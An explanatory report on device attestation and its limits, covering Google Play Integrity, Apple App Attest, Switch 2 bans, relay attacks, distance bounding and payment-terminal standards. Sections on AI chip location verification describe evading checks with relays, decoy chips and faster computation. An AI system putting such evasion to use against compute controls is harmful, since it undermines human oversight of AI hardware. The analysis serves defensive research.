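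Device recall works only for users with a valid Google Play license. For anyone else, the result comes back as unevaluated. If a developer treated that as a clean record, a fraudster could hide his phone's history by using a copy of the app from another source. The developer therefore has to read the device recall result together with the licensing verdict.

Google checks the phone's hardware and system, the app's version and the license, and it stores the flags. The developer has to choose which actions to protect, compare the request hash, connect the verdict with the account and decide what a flag means. Many developers do none of this. MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps downloaded in April 2025 and found no trace of either Google service in about 90 percent of them. Of the 12,847 apps with "bank" in their package names, 1,326 had a trace of at least one service, and 1,005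 of those had only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. The search would have missed a bank that reads Android's hardware attestation directly, so the true share of banks that check phones is probably somewhat higher.

An app that contains Play Integrity may not use it to protect accounts. In most of the 6,281 apps that called the service, the calls came from packages written by other companies. Those companies may check the phone for their own purposes, and the app's developer may never link the result to a customer.

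### Consoles: barring the machine, the account or both

A console maker controls more of the system than Apple or Google does in these examples, because it builds the machine, runs the online service and issues the accounts. It can install a key and a certificate in each console at the factory and recognize that console whenever it connects. The player signs in separately with a network account. The maker can therefore bar the player, the machine or both.

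Nintendo claimed all of these powers shortly before it launched the Switch 2 on June 5, 2025. Morris (2025) reported in *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* that under a new user agreement the company could remotely disable the consoles of people who played pirated games. Nintendo may make its account services, the device or both "permanently unusable in whole or in part". That clause is in the US terms and doesn't apply in Germany, according to heise online's *Nintendo Switch 2*. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns against such restrictions, objects that owners have to leave the decision entirely to Nintendo.

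Within weeks of the launch, Nintendo was cutting Switch 2 consoles off from its online services if their owners had used a cartridge that can hold copied games. These consoles still worked offline, although press reports often called them "bricked". International Business Times Australia's *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault* lists what a banned console loses, including updates, online play, voice and video chat and the online shop. Games on ordinary cartridges still run. Reports differ on games already downloaded. International Business Times Australia includes playing digital games among the losses, while Tom's Hardware says some may remain accessible.

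Tom's Hardware adds that the ban applies to the console, not the user's account. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* reports that it remains after a factory reset, so Nintendo must recognize something in the machine that the owner can't erase, possibly a factory-installed certificate. Nintendo's *Error Code* support page also lists fraudulent transactions and breaches of its Community Guidelines as grounds for permanently banning a console. People do these things through an account, but the ban stays with the console and may affect someone who buys it later.

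TechRadar reported on a Reddit user who bought a Switch 2 at a Walmart and found that Nintendo had already banned it. Android Authority, which seems to describe the same purchase, says the buyer got a $50 discount. The Switch 2 in the case that Tom's Hardware covered cost $450. If a pirate can sell a banned console for $400 to someone who doesn't know about the ban, he loses $50 and the buyer bears most of the penalty, so the ban does little to deter the pirate. A maker that published the serial numbers of banned consoles would protect buyers and make the ban more expensive for pirates.

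Buying second-hand games can also get an honest owner banned. One player bought four used cartridges through Facebook Marketplace, and Nintendo banned his Switch 2 because an earlier owner had apparently copied them. He sent Nintendo photographs of the cartridges and a copy of the listing, and the company lifted the ban within hours. He could recover because he had kept evidence of the purchase and someone at Nintendo looked at it.

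The strongest official response came from Procon-SP, the consumer protection agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo. It first wrote to Nintendo on May 13, 2025, before the Switch 2 went on sale. AnimeNew's *Procon-SP notifies Nintendo about abusive clauses in contract* reports that the agency objected to terms limiting customers' right to sue. On June 25 it also asked Nintendo to change its terms on cutting off consoles. GosuGamers' *Nintendo is under fire in Brazil over 'bricking' practices* reports that the agency considered such bans a breach of Brazil's consumer code, particularly when Nintendo gave no explanation or fair procedure. Nintendo Life (2025) links the complaint to the reports of banned consoles on the second-hand market.

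Warwick, in *Nintendo faces government challenge over Switch 2 nuke powers*, describes a request to change the contract, which is much weaker than a lawsuit, though some headlines called it legal action. Nintendo had 20 days to answer, until July 15, and had made no public statement when GosuGamers reported the request. The agency admitted that it had limited power over a company with no formal legal presence in Brazil.

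In September 2026 Nintendo's system cut off Switch 2 owners who had apparently done nothing wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Nintendo Switch 2 bloccata online* (2026) reports that between September 5 and 7, consoles sold in the United States, Britain, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong displayed the error codes that Nintendo uses for a permanent ban. Many owners said they had never used copied games or altered their consoles. Most got their access back within hours, in several cases by restarting. Owners who contacted Nintendo said that support staff blamed a temporary fault, although one agent had at first blamed illegal software. Nintendo had not published an explanation or the number of consoles affected at the time of these reports, so the evidence for the cause comes from private messages. Mistaken and deserved bans produce the same code, so the owners could not have known that the fault was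 Nintendo's.

### Resold, shared and stolen

A server can't tell whether a reset phone has a new owner, so every scheme has to treat it as either a new device or the old one. App Attest treats it as new, which is fair to a buyer but also lets a fraudster start again with a new key. Apple's count of recent keys may reveal the fraud, and the company offers a separate service, DeviceCheck, for tracking fraud on a device. Device recall treats the phone as the old device, so a buyer may inherit a flag caused by a previous owner.

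Google advises developers to ignore or clear old flags because phones change hands. Suppose that 30 percent of flagged phones change hands each year, an invented figure. After one year, 70 percent would still belong to the person who was flagged. After three years, only 34 percent would, and the flag would be wrong about twice as often as it was right. Google deletes the values three years after the app last read or changed them, but a phone that the app checks every week never reaches that limit. The developer therefore has to set its own cut-off, using the month and year that Google records. Nintendo describes its console bans as permanent, so someone who buys a banned console has to contest the ban.

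Shared devices cause a similar problem without a sale. If two sisters use the same iPad for separate accounts at one bank, the app has to create a key for each of them, because Apple's rule is that a key can belong to only one account. The bank can then block one sister without affecting the other. Device recall is less precise because its flags belong to the device. If a games company flags a family tablet because a boy cheated in one of its games, it may also block his sister from another. Banning a console likewise cuts off everyone who plays on it.

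Under App Attest, a thief who has stolen a customer's banking password has to enroll his own phone, so the bank sees a new key and can ask for more proof. Play Integrity on its own gives no such warning, because the thief's genuine phone gets the same verdicts as the victim's unless the bank has flagged that phone before. The bank therefore needs its own list of the customer's devices. If a thief uses a stolen console account to buy games fraudulently, the console maker can bar the account, which hurts the victim, or bar the console he used, which hurts the thief.

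Under App Attest, a customer with several devices has a separate key on each, and Apple tells developers to be ready to store them all. Every added device is another way into the account. If the customer sells an old iPad without erasing it, the buyer holds a key that the bank still accepts, so the bank should let customers see their registered devices and remove any of them. Extra devices also help people evade bans and limits. A player with a banned Switch 2 can sign in to the same account on another console, because the ban applies to the console, not the account. A person who has used up a free trial can get another by buying a phone that the developer hasn't flagged. He won't buy a $200 phone to get a $10 trial, but a fraudster who expects to steal $5,000 will.

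None of these records includes the person's legal identity. App Attest gives the server a key, and a console identifies a machine and an account name. Google withholds user and device identifiers from developers who use device recall, and forbids them to track individuals with it. A service that needs a legal name has to get it elsewhere, as a bank does when it checks a passport.

Account binding can carry that check forward from one session to the next, but the link may weaken each time the customer changes phones. Suppose a customer shows her passport at a bank branch in 2024 and enrolls a phone. In 2026 she buys a new phone, and the bank lets her enroll it with a code sent to her email address. Every signature from the new phone is valid, and the bank still has a record of seeing her passport. But its only evidence that the new phone belongs to the woman in the passport is that whoever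 enrolled it could read her email.

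## Catching a genuine device that answers for someone else

Account binding assumes that the device signing a request is the one the customer is using. In a relay, a fraudster's altered phone gets a different, genuine phone to sign instead. The bank's checks all pass because a genuine device did sign. The challenge is fresh, the certificate chain leads to Google or Apple, and the key has not been revoked.

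Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, trace the relay attack to a chess trick that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. Someone who doesn't know the rules challenges two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other. He either beats one of them or draws with both, and neither grandmaster can tell from the moves that the other one chose them.

Researchers who study security modules in computers call the same trick a cuckoo attack. *simTPM* (2019) explains that a verifier can tell that a module is genuine, but not that it is in the machine the verifier means to check. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a proposal to check separately that genuine hardware exists, which is all that ordinary attestation establishes, and that this hardware is inside the particular device being checked.

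On phones, the attacker usually has to compromise the phone that signs, but he can then use it to sign for many others. As with a stolen key, each extra customer costs him almost nothing.

### One phone that signs for many

In January 2026 Guardsquare reported that some developers in the Android rooting community had begun passing attestation requests to remote phones. Some of these phones hold a leaked factory key, which stays hidden from anyone searching the internet for keys to revoke. Others instead have one of the start-up flaws that make a modified phone report itself as unmodified.

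Google's short-lived keys will stop relays that rely on a leaked factory key once servers no longer accept factory keys. But a phone with a start-up flaw can keep getting new keys and signing the same false report with each one until Google refuses it certificates. Guardsquare adds that a relay operator can quickly switch to another remote phone after a revocation. Guardsquare gives no figures for how common these relays are.

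The newer keys make a relay easier to notice because each belongs to one phone. If clearly different phones present the same key, someone has copied it or is relaying.

Apple warns of a similar problem on iPhones. A modified app can't produce valid signatures on an unmodified iPhone, but an attacker who has altered iOS might be able to use one phone to sign for many subscribers. Apple considers altering iOS difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud, but it gives developers a way to look for such fraud. Each key may belong to only one account, so the compromised phone has to create a new key for every subscriber. When a developer's server submits the receipt from enrollment, Apple reports approximately how many keys the phone has attested for that app in the past 30 days.

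The number should be low, but it also rises when an honest owner reinstalls the app or does something else that forces it to create a new key. Apple therefore tells developers to learn what is typical among their own users before deciding what is suspicious. It also says no method can detect fraud with certainty.

A relay can exploit two gaps in the count. First, each count covers only one app, so a phone that signs for three subscribers at each of a hundred services looks ordinary to all of them. Second, the relay's first subscribers enroll while the count is still low. To catch them, the developer has to ask Apple for an updated count later, and the sample receipt in Apple's documentation can't be renewed until a month after it was created.

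### A bank card that pays for a stranger's ring

Drimer and Murdoch demonstrated a relay attack on Chip & PIN, Britain's card payment system. In their scenario, a restaurant customer puts her card into what looks like an ordinary terminal to pay £20 for lunch. The waiter controls the terminal, which forwards messages between her card and a fake card that an accomplice has put into a jeweler's genuine terminal to buy a £2,000 ring. Her card approves the £2,000, and she can't see that amount because the card has no screen.

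With the consent of a merchant and a cardholder, the researchers tried this on a terminal in normal use, and the payment went through even though they had not extracted any secret from the card. The UK payment association said at the time that it knew of no real cases. The researchers thought criminals had easier methods, since card fraud already cost British banks £428 million in 2006.

The researchers found several simple remedies inadequate. Customers could not be expected to spot a fake terminal when Visa had approved 304 designs from 88 manufacturers. Stricter deadlines for the card's normal replies would help only a little. One handheld card reader still worked when the researchers delayed each reply by three seconds, long enough for a radio signal to travel 450,000 km and back. Even with a tight deadline, the card needs about 100 milliseconds for its calculation. An attacker who makes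 it run 1 percent faster saves a millisecond, in which a signal can travel 300 km.

Their proposed defense, distance bounding, moves the calculation out of the part that the terminal times:

1. The card and the terminal exchange random numbers. The card uses its secret key to turn them into two rows of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1.
2. The terminal sends a random bit. The card immediately replies with the next bit from the first row if it received a 0, or from the second row if it received a 1.
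3. They repeat this 64 times, and the terminal rejects any reply that arrives too late.
4. The bank, which knows the card's key, works out the same two rows and checks the replies.

A distant accomplice has no time to forward each bit, so he has to question the genuine card in advance and guess which bits the terminal will send. He guesses correctly half the time. When he guesses wrong, the card's reply still has an even chance of being the one the terminal expects, so he has a 3/4 chance of getting each reply right. His chance of getting all 64 right is (3/4)^64, or about one in 100 million.

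The researchers built a prototype and tested it over wires of up to two meters. They calculated that an attacker using every trick they knew of, and signals traveling at the speed of light, would have to be within about 6 meters. Light Blue Touchpaper's blog post on the work, *Distance bounding against smartcard relay attacks*, predicted that the risk from relays would become negligible if banks adopted distance bounding.

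The paper describes two limits to distance bounding. The terminal does the timing, so anyone settling a dispute has to trust the terminal. Until every terminal supports distance bounding, a bank can also choose to accept payments without it. Under British practice at the time, customers bore the loss when a fraudster had used the correct PIN, so banks had little reason to refuse these payments. Accepting them would have weakened distance bounding much as accepting software evidence weakened SafetyNet.

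### What a fast answer proves

The same reasoning works over longer distances. The challenge has to reach the key and the answer has to come back, so if signals travel at speed s and the answer arrives time t after the challenge is sent, the key is at most s × t/2 away. *Quantum position verification* gives this rule for signals traveling at the speed of light.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, the figure used in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). If an answer arrives 1 ms after the request, the key that produced it is therefore within 100 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. A 2026 draft from the internet standards body IETF applies the same speed to a device less than a nanosecond away by fiber, which means within 20 cm.

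Suppose a verifier stands 20 km by cable from a registered machine and accepts only answers that arrive within 1 ms. The machine may sign for itself or pass the challenge to a key elsewhere. Ignoring the time needed to compute the answer, the verifier would see this:

| Where the answering key is | Cable distance, one way | Time there and back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registered machine | 20 km | 0.2 ms | Accepted |
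| 30 km beyond it | 50 km | 0.5 ms | Accepted |
| 1,500 km beyond it | 1,520 km | 15.2 ms | Refused |

The check catches the distant relay but would need a limit of 0.3 ms to catch the nearby one, and real networks are rarely that fast, partly because traffic can take indirect routes. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that traveled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. An honest machine 60 km away would fail even a 1 ms limit if its traffic took a 150 km route.

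A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which can carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond. To prove that a key is within 100 km, it would then need an answer within 0.67 ms. A key farther away could not answer in time, but after some experiments with real networks, IAPS thought that machines within 100 km might also fail the test more than half the time.

If the verifier relaxes the limit to 5 ms to spare them, a key could be up to 500 km away. An attacker would need a direct line to use that whole distance. IAPS estimates that leasing a private fiber costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, so a 500 km line would cost about $31,000 to $466,000 a month. That is far too much for a bank fraudster, but it is less than a tenth of the $5 million a month that 10,000 AI chips earned in the earlier example.

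An attacker can also exploit the time a device takes to compute its reply. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, cites about 550 ms for a server's security module to produce a signed report. An attacker who made the module 1 percent faster would save 5.5 ms, enough to hide the key another 550 km away. The verifier can avoid this as distance bounding does, by timing a reply that needs almost no calculation and checking the signature afterwards.

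### The key may be here and the work elsewhere

Timing locates the key that answers, but not the machine that does the work or the person who benefits from it. A thief who has stolen a bank card and watched its owner type the PIN would pass a distance-bounding check, because the card really is at the counter. Similarly, a cloud server may be where its operator claims while the customer using it logs in from another continent.

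Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who extracts a key from an AI chip could move the chip elsewhere and leave a decoy at the registered site to answer challenges. This matters for Nvidia, which is building location software based on the timing principle, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

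Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which an attacker can't copy the way he could copy a key. In a test on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, they matched a single measurement to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and a pair of measurements every time. But each measurement takes about 2.9 seconds. An attacker who sped this up by 1 percent would gain 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel through optical fiber to a chip 2,900 km away and back. They acknowledge that such a speedup might be possible and that their method needs much more testing.

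Another approach ties the answer to a known machine. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, note that a server's attestation certifies what code is running but not where. An attacker could run a customer's work on a server in his own building, where he can tamper with the hardware, and present it as a server in a guarded data center. They propose adding evidence from a security module that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai proposes a simpler method, in which the company signs a certificate for the permanent ID number of each processor it owns and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation. The extra check takes about 5 ms.

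Both remedies work only if the company is honest about its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by cheating. That assumption is reasonable for a customer choosing a large cloud provider, but a regulator may be checking the provider itself. The provider could sign a certificate for a processor in an undeclared building.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) relies on the hardware instead. The component that produces the attestation encrypts the verifier's challenge with a key that only protected hardware in the same machine can derive. If someone has sent the challenge to another machine, the two keys differ and decryption fails. This detects a relay at any distance, but only if the protected hardware's secrets have not leaked.

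### Counting how often a key turns up

A verifier that can't tell where a key is can still notice when it is used too much. It can count the accounts that use one key, the keys that one phone creates, or the places that requests come from. A relay is only worthwhile if many people share a device, and the more people share it, the easier it is to detect.

The limit is hard to set. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank has a million honest customers with one phone each and uses Apple's 30-day count. A fraudster wants to enroll 1,000 false customers a month without reaching the limit.

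| New keys in 30 days that make the bank ask questions | Honest phones questioned | Phones the fraudster needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 or more | 2,000 | 334 |
| 11 or more | 50 | 100 |

At $200 a phone, a fraudster must spend $200,000 to stay within the strictest limit and $20,000 to stay within the loosest, though he can use the same phones again the next month. If 100 careless relay phones exceed all three limits, only about one in 500 questioned phones belongs to a relay under the strictest limit, compared with two in three under the loosest. But the loosest limit also lets a careful fraudster enroll ten customers on each phone unnoticed.

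A second sign can reduce the false alarms. The bank might look for phones with at least four new keys that also send requests from two distant countries within an hour. If the two signs are unrelated and one honest phone in 100 shows the second, perhaps because its owner uses a service that disguises her location, only 20 honest phones show both. The bank would miss a relay that serves customers in one city, because it would not show the second sign.

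An AI chip can't work more than 24 hours a day, so there is a firm limit on the hours that accounts can truthfully report for it. If three accounts each report ten hours of exclusive use of the same chip on the same day, at least one report is false. But a chip that is idle for half the day could still sign for 12 hours of work done elsewhere without exceeding the limit.

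## Deciding what a failed check should do

A bank that detects a phone in a relay, or receives an attestation from a rooted phone, still has to decide what happens to the customer. Google says its Play Integrity service doesn't block anyone itself, and that developers, in this case the bank, decide how to act on its verdicts.

### Refuse, limit, ask or log

When a check fails, the bank can refuse the request, allow a limited version of it, ask for more proof, or allow it and log the failure for later.

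The social network X refuses sign-ins that fail its strict check. According to PiunikaWeb, it requires the strong verdict regardless of app version, which suggests that X enforces the rule on its servers.

ASN Bank in the Netherlands seems to limit its app on phones without Google's certification. Since mid-October 2026, customers have reported that the app opens and shows their accounts on these phones but sometimes blocks payments through Wero, a European payment service. anoni.net's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collected these reports and found no announcement from the bank. Google gives another example of a limit, in which a game puts all its less trusted players on the same server. They can still play, and any cheats among them spoil fewer games for honest players.

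A service might add a verification step when someone opens an account on a doubtful phone. It can also ask the customer to fix the problem, for example by closing an app that can record the screen.

Google advises developers to decide which actions to protect, log the check's verdicts without acting on them, compare the verdicts with their records of past abuse, and only then introduce restrictions gradually. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* also recommends several levels of response, because attackers find a range of outcomes harder to imitate than a plain yes or no.

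The best response to a failed check depends on how many honest customers fail it and how much each fraud costs. In an invented example, a million honest customers and 500 fraudsters use a bank's transfer service in a month. The phones of 20,000 honest customers (2 percent) and 450 fraudsters (90 percent) fail the check. Each successful fraud costs the bank $1,000, and each honest customer it turns away costs it $50 in support calls and lost business.

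| Response to a failed check | Fraud prevented | Cost to the bank | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $450,000 | $1,000,000 | −$550,000 |
| Limit transfers to $100 a month | $405,000 | $100,000, if one honest customer in ten needs to send more | $305,000 |
| Ask for more proof, at $3 a person | $360,000, if one fraudster in five still gets through | $111,000, if one honest customer in 20 gives up | $249,000 |
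| Only log | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing the action does worst because 44 honest customers fail the check for every fraudster who does. It becomes better than asking for more proof only when each fraud costs about $10,000 or more. Limiting the action does best, but a bank can't limit every action. For example, a customer either changes the phone number on her account or doesn't, so the bank has to choose between refusing the change and asking for more proof.

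### When no verdict arrives

Sometimes the server gets no verdict. A system that then lets the user in fails open, and one that shuts the user out fails closed.

Verification services sometimes fail. Google's *Incident affecting Play Integrity API* (2024) records intermittent trouble from May 24 to May 26, when some requests from developers' servers failed or took longer than usual. Google's status page lists another incident in January 2025 that lasted an hour and 35 minutes. An incident that began in June 2026 lasted 15 days, but the updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Google incident* (2026) mention delays for apps turning the service on for the first time, so it may have had little effect on established apps.

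A bank that failed closed, refusing anyone without a verdict, would have turned away some honest customers on and off for about two days in May 2024. Failing open avoids this, but fraudsters control their own phones and can block the verdict. If the bank accepts every missing verdict, they can bypass the check whenever they like, as emulators did with SafetyNet.

The bank can often tell an outage from a trick by checking whether other customers' phones are affected. The service is probably down if verdicts stop arriving from most phones at once, but if they stop arriving from only one phone in a thousand, the bank should treat those phones as having failed.

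A bank can also use its own records to keep recognizing enrolled phones if Apple's App Attest service stops working, because App Attest certifies each key only once. Only new enrollments would have to wait. Play Integrity needs Google for each new verdict, and Google advises against reusing old ones because an attacker could take a verdict from a good phone and use it elsewhere.

Failing closed would be expensive for operators of AI chips. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example earned $5 million a month, or about $7,000 an hour. If a rule required them to stop whenever the verifier was down, an outage as long as the one in May 2024 would cost their operator about $360,000. A gentler rule could let the chips finish jobs already started but block new ones.

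### What happened to apps when SafetyNet ended

Google's shutdown of SafetyNet in January 2025 was in effect a permanent outage. Three months later, MacDonald and Herwig collected the 125,421 Android apps for AttestLens from AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg archive of more than 13 million apps. They built sample apps that used each of Google's services and noted which pieces of text remained after the usual tools compiled and scrambled the code. They then searched the collected apps for those pieces of text.

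| Category | How they chose the apps | Apps | No trace of either service | Only SafetyNet, among apps with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% |
| Banking | "bank" in the package name | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | "crypto" in the package name | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
| Government | Package name starting with "gov." | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
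| Games | Part of the published games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Random | Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% |

Three-quarters of the banking apps with a check therefore relied solely on one that no longer worked. If those apps had refused every customer without a SafetyNet result, they would have locked out all their customers in January. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the apps either did not use SafetyNet to protect their main functions or failed open, letting customers in without a result. An app that permanently fails open is no harder for a fraudster to use than one that never had a check.

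This inference is reasonable, but MacDonald and Herwig did not run the apps to test it, and there are other possible explanations for the leftover code. A bank might have removed the check from its server and left the old code in its app. A marker can also come from a library that the app includes but never uses. Some of the apps may have had no active developer. In the government group, more than half had gone over two and a half years without an update. MacDonald and Herwig compared older versions of those apps and found that nine had replaced SafetyNet with Play Integrity, seven had removed it, and 90 still had only SafetyNet. Neglect may explain more of the leftover code than any decision to let users in.

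The figures also have limits as a measure of bank security:

- Choosing apps by package name misses banks whose package names don't contain "bank". It also includes a few apps that aren't banks, such as two of the 59 that MacDonald and Herwig checked by hand.
- Each app counts once, so a small lender's forgotten app counts as much as the app of a bank with millions of customers.
- A marker shows that an app contains the code for a check. It doesn't show whether the app runs the check or what the server does with the result.
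- Besides hardware attestation that a bank reads directly, the search missed Samsung's and Huawei's own services.

MacDonald and Herwig found no sign that banking apps without Google's Play Integrity check made up for it with other defenses. About 52 percent of those apps ran their own checks for signs of rooting, compared with 86 percent of the apps that called Play Integrity.

### Honest customers who fail

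Some phones fail the check even though their owners have never altered them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that owners of Google's Pixel 4, 4 XL and 4a had suddenly lost their certification, and with it contactless payment in Google Wallet. Their phones had the original software and a locked bootloader, and resetting them reportedly made no difference. Elliott, announcing the stricter strong verdict for Google, had advised developers to offer a fallback to users who couldn't get it, but these owners did not seem to have one.

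A device that passes attestation can still be refused. Android Authority's *Google Wallet broken on your Pixel?* (2026) describes a bug in Android 17 that made Wallet reject some Pixel phones even though they passed Play Integrity. Google fixed the bug on its servers in July.

GrapheneOS users fail the check because Google has not certified their operating system. According to It's FOSS's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*, the project doesn't try to fake certification because Google could break any workaround.

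GrapheneOS wants banks to read the hardware attestation themselves, and it publishes the signing key fingerprints they need for each supported phone model that still gets security updates. An owner who installed an altered copy of GrapheneOS would have to sign it with a different key, so the fingerprint would not match. GrapheneOS concludes that apps refusing its users are enforcing Google's business interests rather than security.

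Attackers can get around hardware attestation through the start-up flaws that Guardsquare found, so the project overstates its case when it says that stealing an attestation key is the only practical way. But Play Integrity's strong verdict relies on the same hardware attestation, so these flaws are no reason to prefer Google's service.

The company behind Wero has given a different reason for choosing Play Integrity. *荷蘭 ASN Bank 的 Wero 付款與 Play Integrity 檢查* (2026), the Chinese version of the anoni.net article, summarizes a letter posted online by a customer, in which the company reportedly wrote that hardware attestation can prove where a key is stored but not that the app and the operating system are intact. This is wrong about the operating system that the phone started with, because the attestation identifies it. The point about the app is stronger, because the hardware relies on the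 operating system to report which app is asking. A bank therefore has to decide whether it trusts GrapheneOS before it can trust what GrapheneOS reports about the app.

Google makes that judgment for the systems it certifies, which have to pass hundreds of compatibility tests. A bank that made the same judgment for other systems would also have to update its list whenever a new phone model came out. Even so, GrapheneOS says six to eight banking companies have changed about 12 apps to admit its users, according to IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche*. The project also estimates that about 90 percent of banking apps already worked, which is plausible because AttestLens found no trace of Google's checks in about the same share.

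The objection is most persuasive when a service accepts much less secure phones. Horne (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that GrapheneOS accuses the financial company Revolut of shutting out its users while still supporting Android 9, which came out in 2018. GrapheneOS says Revolut cites security but is really enforcing Google Play licensing. Whatever Revolut's actual rule is, a bank that required the device verdict from everyone could produce the same result, because Google can give that verdict to an old phone without hardware evidence or recent updates, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone can't get it.

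How much a refusal hurts users also depends on their alternatives. GrapheneOS users can pay by phone with apps other than Google Wallet in parts of Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but North America, where about 35 percent of these users live, has few such apps (Keverenge, 2026, *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*).

Having someone other than Google keep the list of approved operating systems would not be enough to satisfy GrapheneOS. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that the project had rejected Unified Attestation, a proposed European alternative to Google's service, because phone makers would manage the list. The project objects to letting companies that sell phones decide which operating systems can run apps.

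### Google's evidence

Google's main evidence that the check is worth these drawbacks is its own claim that apps with Play Integrity features have 80 percent less unauthorized use. Google published the figure in December 2024 and again in October 2025, without explaining its method or defining unauthorized use. In the later post, Google uses "unauthorized access" for people who did not install or pay for an app through Google Play. If the 80 percent figure uses that meaning, it may reflect a drop in piracy more than a drop in bank fraud.

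Other defenses may also explain part of the difference. MacDonald and Herwig found that 94 percent of the apps calling the service also checked for rooting, checked for tampering while running, or restricted which servers they trusted. A better test would turn enforcement on for a random half of an app's users and compare both fraud and the number of honest users who lose access, which Google's figure leaves out.

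The argument about convenience has more support. A bank that reads hardware attestations itself has to keep up with changes such as the new root certificate of February 2026. Google handles these changes for banks that use Play Integrity, but those banks depend on Google's servers for every verdict. GrapheneOS points out that a bank reading attestations itself needs Google only for regular copies of the revocation list.

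### The plan to extend the check to websites

In May 2023 Google engineers proposed a similar check for the web, called Web Environment Integrity (Wiser, 2023, *Intent to Prototype*). A website could ask the browser for a signed token showing that an attester, usually the operating system, trusted the device and its software. Websites already look for bots by collecting many small details about a visitor's device, which also lets them track people. Wiser hoped the token would replace this tracking.

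Critics expected websites to use the token to turn people away. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted in *WEI?* that some sites would block anyone without an approved operating system and browser. In the discussion of Wiser's proposal, Rick Byers, a Chromium developer, asked what would happen to someone who built a new browser. Others complained that banking apps already shut out people with rooted phones.

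Wiser shared the concern and suggested a holdback, in which browsers would withhold the token from some visits. A site that blocked every visit without a token would then lose many ordinary visitors too. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, of which 950,000 come from people whose browsers can supply a token, 20,000 from people whose browsers can't, and 30,000 from bots. Without a holdback, blocking visits that lack a token stops the bots but also blocks 20,000 visits from people. If browsers withhold the token from 10 percent of eligible visits, the same rule blocks 115,000 visits from people, which few sites would accept.

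The holdback also protects bots, because the site can't distinguish them from the 95,000 genuine visits without a token. Wiser acknowledged this and said anti-fraud companies had told Google the token would be less useful to them. In September 2023 a Google representative told a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, that feedback had shown the holdback did not go far enough. According to the minutes, W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), he added that neither browsers nor users had a reason to maintain it, and that Google was no longer exploring the proposal for the web.

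Google (2023) announced the withdrawal on November 2. It planned instead to test a narrower check for video and audio embedded in Android apps and had no plans to extend it to browsers.

Mozilla (2026) has since argued that most websites don't need to know what software a visitor uses. Bots do harm by acting in huge numbers, so a site only needs to know whether a visitor has stayed within a limit. Mozilla proposes tying that limit to something an attacker can't easily get in large numbers, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account. A visitor without one would face the same puzzles and sign-up forms as today. The design is still a sketch that needs security analysis, and it addresses mass abuse, not a single fraudster with a stolen bank password.

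### What a written policy has to settle

A bank, game company or regulator that acts on attestations should be able to answer these questions before it turns enforcement on:

- Which response does each verdict trigger for each action? Checking a balance and changing an account's phone number may need different rules.
- How many honest users will fail? A trial period of logging can estimate this, but the number will change as phones age and manufacturers stop updating them.
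- What other proof can someone offer, and does it work without the phone that failed?
- Who can declare that the verifying service is down? The policy should also state which actions the server will then allow, and for how long.
- What happens to honest users when the platform owner revokes a key that their devices share?
- Who decides which systems are acceptable, and what evidence would add a new one to the list?
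- Who reviews a mistaken refusal, like those that Switch 2 owners reported in September 2026, and how soon?
- Who will replace the check if its provider retires it, as Google did with SafetyNet?

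## Controlling devices over their whole life: payment terminals

Payment terminals are the devices on shop counters that read a card and take its PIN. The card industry tries to control how they travel from the factory, who repairs them and when they must be replaced, whereas a bank that checks a customer's phone controls none of these things. A terminal spends its working life among people whom the bank doesn't fully trust. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) mentions merchants, corrupt employees, customers who can handle the terminal for long enough, and fraudsters posing as service engineers. The terminal has to protect both the banks, whose encryption keys it holds, and the customers, whose PINs and card details it handles and who had no part in choosing it.

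### What the laboratories test

The card industry's main standard for payment terminals is PIN Transaction Security (PCI PTS), published by the PCI Security Standards Council. A manufacturer submits a terminal to an approved laboratory. If the terminal passes, the Council lists the model publicly with an expiry date.

Version 6.1 of the standard, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), requires a tamper-responsive casing. If someone drills into the terminal, dissolves part of it or opens its cover, it must immediately erase its sensitive data and stop working. The Council accepts that almost any physical barrier gives way to enough time and effort, so it sets minimum scores for how hard a successful attack has to be. The scores depend on factors such as the time, skill and equipment that the attack needs. One minimum covers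 finding the attack and carrying it out for the first time, and another covers the carrying out alone:

| What the attacker wants | Finding the attack and carrying it out | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| The keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| PINs typed on the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Data passing through the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
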